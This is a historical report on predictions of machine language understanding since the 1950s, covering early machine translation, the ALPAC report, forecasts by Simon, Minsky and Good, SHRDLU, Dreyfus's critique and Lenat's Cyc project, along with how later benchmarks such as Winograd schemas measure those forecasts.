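# Forecasts of machine language understanding since the 1950s: what was expected, what arrived late, and what the record says about present progress

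## What was forecast, and which tests later measured it

In artificial intelligence (AI), language understanding is a program's ability to work out what a text means well enough to answer questions about it or act on it. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, when the practical goal was machine translation. From early on, some of them predicted dates by which machines would translate, take dictation, learn from books and share the everyday knowledge that people use when they read. Most of those dates fell before 2000, and the predictions were not met in time. Much of the missing ability then arrived within a few years around 2019, through a method very different from the one behind the best-documented of the failed forecasts. What we can conclude about present progress from this history depends on what each forecaster promised and whether anyone could tell if the promise had come true.

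### What makes a forecast checkable

In this report, a forecast is a claim that a named capability will exist by a stated or implied date. To mark it right or wrong, a later reader also needs a criterion for saying that the capability has arrived. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a talk in 1957 that contains both good and bad examples, as Muehlhauser (2016) records in a study of early predictions about AI. Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. This forecast has an explicit capability and date, and the chess world supplies the criterion. It was wrong, since no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon also expected that within the same ten years computers would compose music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value, but he didn't specify which critics or how many. He also said that machines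 would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which can never quite be marked wrong because he gave no year.

This kind of vagueness is also common outside AI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, partly because so many were too imprecise to judge. The study quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which is easy to check. It also quotes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which is harder to judge because it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess, would count.

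Some forecasters use trend extrapolation, extending a measured rate of improvement into the future. Muehlhauser's 2016 study lists only three individual forecasts of human-level AI for the years 1971 to 1992, and all three extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. This method produces a clear date, but it does not show that human-level AI will arrive when the computing power does.

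Early AI forecasters also seldom indicated how confident they were. They mostly gave only dates, so when a date passes, readers can't tell whether the forecaster had been nearly certain or guessing loosely. Even a verbal estimate can be ambiguous. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, writing in the Wall Street Journal (2015), describe a 1951 American intelligence report that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the analyst who explained the phrase to a puzzled official, had meant odds of about 65%, but his colleagues' interpretations ranged from 20% to 80%.

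### Why "understands language" is hard to check

Conversation lacks the rules and the winner that make a chess program easy to judge. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, was an early example of the problem. Terry Winograd described how it worked in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971). When a user asked what time it was, ELIZA rearranged the words and asked why the user wanted to know. The word "mother" triggered a stock request to hear more about the family. People still felt understood, so the impression a program makes in conversation is poor evidence of what it can do.

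Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions used to compare systems, can be misleading. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe an example in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. Each item had a short argument and two statements, and the program had to pick the statement that fitted the argument. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the statements were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its denial. BERT, a Google program of 2018, scored close to human level. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the questions so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of random guessing.

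The benchmark was a surrogate test, a narrow test that people treat as evidence of a broader ability it does not measure directly. School exams are also surrogates, and they work because pupils make familiar kinds of mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam written for people is valid for a machine only if the machine's misunderstandings resemble human ones. For example, a teacher may assume that a pupil who explains an ABAB rhyme scheme can also use it. Models have explained it correctly and then failed to apply it in ways no such pupil would. Mancoridis and colleagues found this type of failure in every domain they tested.

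The trouble with tests stems from a disagreement about what understanding is. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as deeply divided. It retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps the cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't send anything useful because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. One reply is that nobody perceives prime numbers either,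 and that the meaning of such words lies largely in their relations to other words, which are abundant in text.

Other researchers want to settle the matter by looking inside the models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the structures found there make it hard to maintain that the models merely imitate. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) separates shallow from deep understanding and gives GPT-2, a 2019 model, as a clear example of the shallow kind because it was fluent but poor at using language to get things done. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) treats the use of language as the criterion.

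That last criterion is convenient for judging old forecasts, whatever its philosophical merits. Forecasters mostly predicted what machines would do, such as translate a text or learn from it, and we can check whether machines did those things without deciding what the octopus knows.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

The Winograd schema challenge takes its name from an example in Winograd's thesis. In the example, a program has to translate into French a sentence saying that the city councilmen refused the women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. French has a masculine and a feminine "they", so the program must determine which group feared violence. If the sentence instead ends "because they advocated revolution", the grammar is the same but "they" refers to the women, so the correct French pronoun changes.

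The better-known 1972 wording refers to demonstrators instead of women: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A second version differs only in using "advocated" instead of "feared."

In the first version "they" refers to the councilmen. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains what a reader must know to see this. A council that fears demonstrators will be violent has a reason to refuse them a permit, but it rarely has one just because the demonstrators themselves fear violence. In the second version "they" refers to the demonstrators, because a council has a reason to turn down a group that advocates violence, but would have no such reason if the council itself advocated it. Readers are also helped by the stereotype that councils favour order. A program that always chose the nearer noun would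 get one sentence right and the other wrong.

This is commonsense knowledge, the everyday facts that writers leave out of the text because they assume their readers already have them, such as that a large object does not fit in a small container. It also includes social customs. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) gives the example of Sam and Bill, who wanted to take the girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". The reader takes "they" to be Sam and Bill because, by custom, whoever does the inviting pays. Each such fact is easy to state, but there are a great many of them, and no one knows in advance which ones a reader will need for the next sentence.

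### Which came first, the forecasts or the tests

Forecasts for the 1990s were about reading, translation, dictation and common sense. Forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s did not predict scores on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Although the original example is much older, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test built from such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, only in 2010 and 2011. At its one contest, in 2016, no system did much better than chance, but by the end of 2019 the best had passed 90%. Nobody in the 1990s forecast scores on today's exam benchmarks either, since the main projects that set machines school science exams began in 2003.

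The later tests therefore measure, long after the due date, how far off the forecasts were. If the best programs of 2016 could not reliably resolve pronouns, such as working out who feared violence, then no machine of 1994 was ready to educate itself from ordinary texts. A high score in 2019 is weaker evidence that such a machine had arrived, because resolving pronouns is a small part of reading.

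### Writing knowledge in, or learning it from examples

Symbolic AI is the approach in which people write knowledge and rules into a program in an explicit formal language. Winograd's program, which held a conversation about toy blocks on a simulated table, worked this way. Its entries recorded, for example, that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B2 supports B3. One rule stated that only animate things can pick something up, and another entry classed the table as inanimate, so the program answered no when a user asked whether the table could pick up blocks. It did very well within that small world, but someone had to write in every fact it would need beyond it, and facts depend on other facts. Douglas Lenat (1989) points out in *When Will Machines Learn?* that a program cannot properly hold the concept of laying eggs in water until someone has also entered eggs and water. His project,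 Cyc, already had about half a million entries by then.

In statistical learning, a program sets its own internal numbers from many examples. It represents each word as a list of numbers, predicts a word from its neighbours, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Because "coffee" and "tea" both often appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", their lists become similar after many adjustments, even though no one has labelled either word as a drink. The idea is as old as the first forecasts. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth wrote that one knows a word "by the company it keeps".

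A language model applies statistical learning to running text. It is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, and its output is a probability for each candidate. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model of this kind calculates the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each word given all the words before it. It can attempt a Winograd schema without any rule about containers. Given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", we replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version the model gives the higher probability. People still dispute whether a correct answer reflects knowledge of sizes or only patterns in English prose. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a result that shows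 why the dispute persists. GPT-4, a 2023 model, decoded a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, but the effect has not vanished.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on examples of one task. For pronouns, the examples would be thousands of sentences, each with the correct referent marked. Because the model starts with what it learned from general text, fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than training from scratch. It accounts for much of the jump in scores in 2019. A fine-tuned model's score therefore measures what it can do after practice on the same type of question as in the test.

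### The forecasts and their due dates

The main source for the early dates is Muehlhauser's 2016 study, which traced well-known predictions to their original texts and found that people often exaggerate them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, so this famous line does not belong among the forecasts.

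Lenat's forecast and its outcome are the best documented. A year after the forecast's due date, Lenat (1995) wrote that his team had built Cyc without relying on automatic learning or language understanding. In *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, written when the project was 31 years old, the journalist Will Knight described its knowledge base as only then ready for use.

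| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Practical machine translation (from 1954) | Within a few years | In 1966 an official committee found no machine translation of general scientific text, and none in immediate prospect |
| Simon (1960): machines technically capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | No such machines in 1980 |
| Minsky (1967): the problem of AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so roughly the 1990s | Still unsolved in 2000 |
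| The mathematician I. J. Good (1970): a machine that far surpasses any human intellect | About 1994, give or take ten years | None by 2004 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project (1981): intelligent computers | 1991 | The ten years ended without them |
| Lenat (1989): a machine that learns mostly on its own and from online texts | End of 1994 | Cyc still depended on hand-written knowledge in 1995 |
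| Forecasts of AI abilities and test scores (from 2016) | Various dates in the 2020s and later | Many of the abilities arrived early |

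## The first forecasts, 1954 to 1973: translation and general intelligence

Public expectations of machine translation go back to a demonstration at IBM's headquarters in New York on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions, one every six or seven seconds. Linguists from Georgetown University, led by Leon Dostert, had designed the system with IBM's staff. The machine translated more than sixty sentences, most of them about chemistry, and the results read well. One was "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

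### Six rules and 250 words

The program was tiny. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes a dictionary of 250 items, which counted word stems and endings separately, and six rules for choosing and ordering English words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for instance, may belong to a word for "angle" or a word for "coal". The dictionary listed both meanings, along with a code that made the program check the next item. The ending *-a* carried a second code, which selected "angle", while *-ya* led to "coal". Another rule dealt with word order. Russian reverses the two words of "major general", so the first Russian word carried the code 21 and the second carried 110. When the program met 110, it looked back for 21 and, if it found it, swapped the words.

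In IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". That meant between 1957 and 1959, although "may well be" leaves some room for error and "important functional areas" leaves more. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he badly underestimated the remaining work. He thought a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general.

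The newspapers were more enthusiastic. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), in the New York Times, reported that the people behind the system expected it to make translation "quick, accurate and easy" within a few years. The New York Herald Tribune promised that the machine would one day handle a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins found this promise in no other newspaper and suspects that the reporter made it up, so it shouldn't count against Dostert.

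### Why the system could not grow

The English was good because the designers had heavily restricted the task. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents, and Paul Garvin, the linguist who wrote the rules, chose equivalents that sounded natural in the sample sentences. He entered the Russian verb for "is determined" as a single unit, so the program needed no grammar of verbs. Russian has no word for "the", which makes translation into English harder for any program. Garvin mostly avoided this problem by picking sentences whose translations didn't need the word. The sample had no questions, no negatives and no compound sentences.

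Extending this program to ordinary scientific articles would require a bigger dictionary, and many of the new words would have several English equivalents. Some of the old words would also need more equivalents, such as the Russian preposition *k*, which the program translated only as "to" or "for" though it has many other translations. Choosing among them would require more clues, but the program's rules used only neighbouring items, and in a long sentence the word that determines the right choice may be some distance away. To find that word, the program would have to work out how the parts of the sentence fit together, which it couldn't begin to do without categories such as noun and verb. Its codes recorded which items went together in the sample and contained no information about other kinds of Russian sentences.

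Georgetown's own researchers soon reached this conclusion. After a government grant arrived in 1956, they studied the old coding for a few months and then abandoned it. The demonstration had still partly succeeded, since Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract research money.

Later programs with much larger dictionaries had the same difficulty with word meanings. In the 1960s, a program used by the US Air Force translated the cells of different tissues in a Russian article on space biology as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian has one word for "cell" and "cage" and another for "tissue" and "fabric". A special dictionary for biology would fix this mistake, but it would mistranslate the word in the occasional biology article that mentions a cage.

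### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, gave the best-known argument that some of these mistakes would remain however good the dictionaries and grammars became. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had appointed him in 1951 to look into machine translation, and he was probably the only person then spending more than half his working time on it. He estimated that by 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full-time and spent about three million dollars a year. That autumn he visited almost all the major American groups. His survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), concluded that early progress had been misleading, because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were the easy ones.

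Bar-Hillel's main example appears in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his survey (Bar-Hillel, 1960). A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The text then says, "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader takes it to mean the enclosure, and a translator must do the same, since most languages use different words for the two.

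Many researchers believed that a program could settle such cases by looking at enough of the surrounding text. The idea came from a 1949 memorandum by the mathematician Warren Weaver, which had started much of the research. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding text is enough only for an intelligent reader. Readers use, without noticing, a fact that isn't in the story, that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. He added a sharper pair of examples, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." Both contain the same words, so a program that translates by which words occur together will choose the French word *plume*, a writing pen, both times and get the second sentence wrong. Winograd schemas later used similar pairs of sentences.

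When Bar-Hillel presented the argument to his colleagues, they usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd, because what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them in the situations where a person would.

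The lack of any proposal in 1960 was a good reason to expect no solution soon, but it only weakly supported his claim that no "imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen". Some contemporaries disagreed with him. In England, Masterman (1959) proposed to find what his awkward sentences had in common and deal with those features, and she held that fully automatic, reasonably idiomatic translation was feasible.

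Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were nearly finished. Take a Russian sentence of twenty words, with two possible English renderings per word on average. This gives some tens of thousands of possible versions of the whole sentence. Suppose a program settles all but four words, and each of those still has three possible renderings. Then

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

versions remain. Going from tens of thousands to 81 looks like more than 99% of the work, but the four remaining words may be the ones that require knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a name he took from earlier writers: the last 20% of a task can take many times the effort of the first 80%. He thought that even four was optimistic, since no method of the time could get below five or six unresolved words in an average sentence without seriously risking the quality of the translation.

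He accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific writing, and that whole articles might contain none. But as long as they turned up sometimes, a service that promised human-quality translation would need a person to check its output. He therefore recommended that machines and human editors share the work, and thought commercial services of this kind were within reach.

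Bar-Hillel's forecast held for several decades but eventually proved wrong, because today's language models handle his sentence easily. He also remarked in passing that he did not believe machines unable to learn would ever translate well consistently, and this has held up better. But he warned against letting a machine choose between meanings by frequency alone, and he thought the field overrated statistics. Language models learn from statistical patterns in text, although these patterns are far richer than the word counts he had in mind.

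### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported this research for about a decade. They asked for a review, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. The committee used "machine translation" to mean useful output that no person had edited.

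Much of the evidence is in one chapter, the National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*. It describes a 1965 test in which people read English translations of Russian documents, made either by humans or by the Air Force's program. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of the human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output by hand reduced these gaps, but comprehension in the earth sciences was still 23% lower. Readers could understand most of the raw output, but reading it was slow and the text was sometimes misleading. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while human translators on contract charged $33.

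The committee printed samples from four recent programs next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration and noted that the older English was easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this unfair because the recent programs had to translate an article nobody had prepared them for, while the 1954 program handled only sentences chosen for it. He is right that the comparison is a poor measure of progress, but it does show that results on the 1954 sentences were a poor guide to performance on real articles. John Pierce, the committee's chairman, wrote that small-scale experiments had "proved seriously deceptive", and that the real problems appeared only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and body of text.

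Grammar was one of the problems that a small sample had hidden. In the mid-1950s most linguists believed that ordinary sentences usually had only one grammatical structure. Researchers then wrote grammars for computers and had programs list every structure the rules allowed. The programs found several readings of sentences that had seemed clear. Readers had been dismissing the alternatives without noticing them. Better grammars therefore gave the machine more readings, and it still needed a way to choose among them.

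Hutchins shows that the ALPAC report only partly deserves its reputation for ending machine translation research. Large-scale American funding did stop for about twenty years, but Georgetown's money had run out in 1963, three years before the report, and work at the University of Texas went on until 1975. He also thinks the well-known figure of $20 million spent on machine translation is too high, and the true amount may have been nearer $12 or $13 million. The committee wanted the government to keep funding research on language and computers, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year.

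Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, made perhaps the best forecast in the report. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the basic knowledge it required. He had written in 1964 that the field had run into a "semantic barrier", and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text.

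### What Simon and Minsky said

In the same years a few researchers made much broader forecasts about machine intelligence. The best known come from a banquet address that Herbert Simon gave to a society of operations researchers in 1957, published as joint work in Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess championship and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

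Simon and Newell appear to have meant their forecasts seriously, even though they made them in an after-dinner talk. They stood by them when the mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that their claims were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing" (Garvey, 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). They replied that they wanted intellectual leaders to pay attention to developments they judged "to be only a decade off".

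Simon's forecast of 1960 is harder to interpret. People usually quote him as saying that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser found that the original sentence is part of a discussion of comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever does it best relative to the other things they could be doing. People can therefore keep a job even if a machine is able to do it. Simon expected them to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, dealing with customers face to face and solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting general human-level intelligence. The context does show that Simon did not expect machines to replace everyone by 1980, but he still wrote, wrongly, that they would be technically capable of all this work.

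Marvin Minsky's statements are less precise. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. This is the strongest forecast we can safely attribute to him.

*Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising that in three to eight years a machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that it would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky denied saying this, and there are other good reasons to distrust the quotation. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about. He wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could hardly get down a straight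 corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach described seeing things he had never seen.

It is less clear what Minsky did believe in 1970. He later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981, after the early optimism had failed.

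In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin to design better machines in 1978, and that science would then advance explosively. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond human intellect around 1994, sixteen years later than his earlier date. He was also unusual in giving a margin of error.

### What other researchers expected in 1972

Simon, Minsky and Good chose to publish predictions, but most early papers on AI made none. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the first survey of the field, which was more systematic. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. Muehlhauser gives their estimates of when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human.

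| Expected wait | Period, counted from 1972 | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. About three quarters of the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, and the largest group chose the longest option. Two years earlier, *Life* had reported that many researchers said they needed only fifteen years. Either Darrach spoke to unusually optimistic people or he exaggerated what they told him. The 27% who expected to wait twenty years or less were clearly wrong, but they were a minority, so the failed forecasts don't represent the opinion of the whole field. Respondents weren't asked how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

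### SHRDLU and its world of blocks

Around the time of the survey, researchers also had a new reason for optimism. Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the program that could discuss and move toy blocks on a simulated table. It handled language that the translation programs had failed to handle. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it could not tell which one the user meant. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, the program first stated which block it took "it" to mean. It could also identify a block from the phrase "the one which I told you to pick up".

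ELIZA had only rearranged the user's words, but SHRDLU's answers depended on facts about the blocks. The program turned each sentence into a procedure that searched its records. For "the pyramid", it looked for pyramids, and if it found more than one match, it prompted the user to specify which. This worked because Winograd had defined everything in the simulated world, so the records were complete. A program can easily hold all the relevant facts about a table of blocks, so Bar-Hillel's objection did not apply to SHRDLU. The objection still applied to the sentence about the councilmen in Winograd's thesis, because nobody had written down what a reader needs to know about councils and protest.

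*SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* explains why SHRDLU impressed experts as well as outsiders. An outsider who read the conversations might have imagined a very complicated mind behind them. Experts knew the program was fairly simple, which encouraged them because it suggested that understanding language might be simple too. The essay defends this as a reasonable inference at the time, since the main evidence against it was the failure of similar programs in less tidy settings, and most of those failures came later. This is fair to the people who worked on SHRDLU, but it overlooks what translation researchers had already learned. Pierce had warned about miniature models of language four years before Winograd finished the program.

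Winograd himself changed his mind and moved away from this kind of AI in the following years, partly under the influence of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. One reader's comment on the essay quotes his later view that successful communication "depends on the real intelligence on the part of the listener".

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Dreyfus had published his criticism in a 1965 RAND Corporation report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He argued that the programs of the time did not solve problems the way people do, and that this would stop them from getting much further. A chess program searched through large numbers of possible moves, while a good player sees which part of the board matters and calculates only there. With language, people take an ambiguous remark in the sense that suits the situation, usually without considering other senses. A program had to list the possible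 senses and apply a rule to choose between them, and nobody could write enough rules for everyday life.

Historians disagree about whether he was right, and some describe him as badly informed about AI. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the 1965 report he judged its criticisms of the methods then in use largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers mostly ignored the report, and that those who replied often misrepresented it.

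Some of the confusion was Dreyfus's own fault. He often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", which sounds like a claim about every possible program. Muehlhauser points out that elsewhere in the report Dreyfus makes clear he means computers programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. He was right about those methods, because hand-written rules never coped with open-ended language. The broader claim turned out to be false, since language models run on digital computers and pick the right sense of an ambiguous word without a hand-written rule for it.

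Dreyfus cited remarks made at a 1961 panel by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who shared some of his doubts. Shannon suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single part had a simple job and each function was spread over many parts. This describes the neural networks behind today's language models fairly well, except that they are programs and did not need a new type of computer. Shannon was hopeful about the long run, but in 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells in the next decade or two.

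The mistake that links the Georgetown demonstration to SHRDLU is what a 1982 article in *Fortune*, quoted by Muehlhauser, called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that once a simple program works, researchers can extend it into a practical, intelligent machine. According to the article, researchers who tried to take the next step usually ran into the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every element added. If ten words in a text have two meanings each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and with twenty such words there are more than a million.

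Dostert compared his demonstration to the flights at Kitty Hawk, which were a first step towards practical aircraft. Whether a small success leads to a larger one depends on whether the method still works without the restrictions that made the first success possible. The Wrights' method did, since later aircraft flew further and carried more on the same basic principles. Dostert's team had not tried their codes on any text from outside the sample when he made his forecast.

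## Lenat's forecast that machines would learn by reading from 1994

In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to do something close to what Bar-Hillel had thought absurd, which was to give a machine everything a human reader knows. In his project, Cyc, people wrote everyday facts by hand into a knowledge base, using a formal language. Lenat expected that after about ten years the base would be large enough for Cyc to learn the rest by reading. His was the most explicit of the failed forecasts for the 1990s, because he published sizes and dates for the intermediate steps.

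### Why the knowledge had to come first

Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) describes two earlier programs by Lenat that learned on their own. AM, his doctoral project, started from a few mathematical concepts and some rules for judging which ideas were interesting, and arrived at the prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, designed odd fleets of warships that won a national war-game tournament two years running. Both programs eventually stopped making discoveries, and Lenat decided this was because they contained too little knowledge.

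Lenat gave his reasoning in the 1989 article "When Will Machines Learn?". He wrote that most learning "occurs at the fringe of what we already know". People take in a new thing by comparing it with something familiar and noting how it differs. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the paper that set out the plan for Cyc, gives the example of a child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. The comparison is wrong, but it gives the child something to correct. A program that holds a few hundred facts rarely has one close enough to a new fact for a comparison, so it learns slowly, which in turn keeps it from knowing much.

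Lenat saw two solutions. Researchers could find out what evolution has built into babies, put it into a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine live in the world for years, including time in kindergarten. Or they could "prime the pump" by writing down commonsense knowledge, which he put at tens of millions of items. People could then teach the machine much as they teach a pupil, with graded readings and some help with the hard parts. Lenat chose the second approach. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas, a consortium that American companies had founded in 1982 because they feared Japanese competition, funded the work.

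The 1985 plan took a one-volume desk encyclopedia as its raw material. Such a book has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. The staff would enter what each article stated and also what it took for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could enter one paragraph a day and put the total effort at about 150 person-years, which works out if a person-year has 200 working days:

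30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 paragraphs per person-year = 150 person-years

The plan also depended on the team eventually finding few new unstated facts to enter. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens of new commonsense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles, the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. They also wrote down what they would do if each step failed. For example, if they still couldn't represent one sample of each of the roughly 400 kinds of article after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". Machine reading was only a possible shortcut in this plan. If the work fell behind, a language program connected to Cyc might read some of the remaining articles.

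By the end of the decade, the main purpose of the hand-written knowledge base had become to enable the machine to learn by reading. In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" (1991), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's hand-written rules), described three stages. People would first enter knowledge by hand, then the machine would learn mostly from texts and from asking questions, and finally it would make discoveries of its own. They expected each change of method to come when the machine had enough knowledge for the next method to be faster.

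### How Cyc stored a fact and used it

Until about 1991 Cyc stored knowledge in frames. A frame is a form for one concept, with named slots and a value in each slot. The 1985 paper gives part of the frame for irrigating:

| Slot | Value |
|---|---|
| basicKindOf | Transporting |
| transportee | Water |
| destination | Ground |
| recipients | Plants |
| aidsRecipientIn | Growing |

The frame for raining has the same values, so a program that compares the two slot by slot can detect the similarity. Teaching also has recipients, the students, and helps them learn. The slots match but the values differ, and the program could record an analogy in which teachers give out knowledge as irrigation gives out water. Lenat and colleagues hoped that such matches would speed up their own work. Cyc would suggest a similar frame, which someone entering a new concept would copy and edit.

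Frames turned out to be too rigid. A slot links two things, so it is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which links three. It is also awkward for statements about what people believe, and for statements about other statements. The team therefore moved to a form of predicate calculus, the standard language of formal logic. David Whitten (1996), in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, lists its main operators, among them ForAll, ThereExists and LogImplication ("if … then"). In simplified notation, the fact that every person has a mother becomes:

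ForAll x: Person(x) → ThereExists y: Mother(y, x)

The 1985 paper works through an inference about two sentences that John McCarthy had suggested: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death, though neither sentence says so. To get there a program needs rules such as these, where p is a person and e an event:

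ForAll p, e: ReactsTo(p, e) → AwareOf(p, e)

ForAll p, e: AwareOf(p, e) → AliveAt(p, e) and (Witnessed(p, e) or HeardOf(p, e))

1. Wellington reacted to Napoleon's death, so by the first rule he was aware of it.
2. By the second rule he was alive when it happened, and he either witnessed it or heard of it.
3. A person can't be in two places at once, so if Wellington was in England he did not witness a death on St. Helena.
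4. He therefore heard of it.

This shows that the news reached Wellington, but it doesn't explain why a reader finds that unsurprising. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to know. The team added that people publicise what happens to the famous, and that rivals take a special interest in each other. They then asked why people pass on news at all, which led them to enter a rough hierarchy of human goals, with self-preservation near the top and curiosity and vengeance further down.

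The logic in this example is easy for a computer. But it starts from the premise that Wellington was reacting to Napoleon's death, which is an interpretation, since the second sentence does not give the cause of his sadness. To learn by reading, Cyc would have to make such interpretations itself.

### From half a million entries to fifty million

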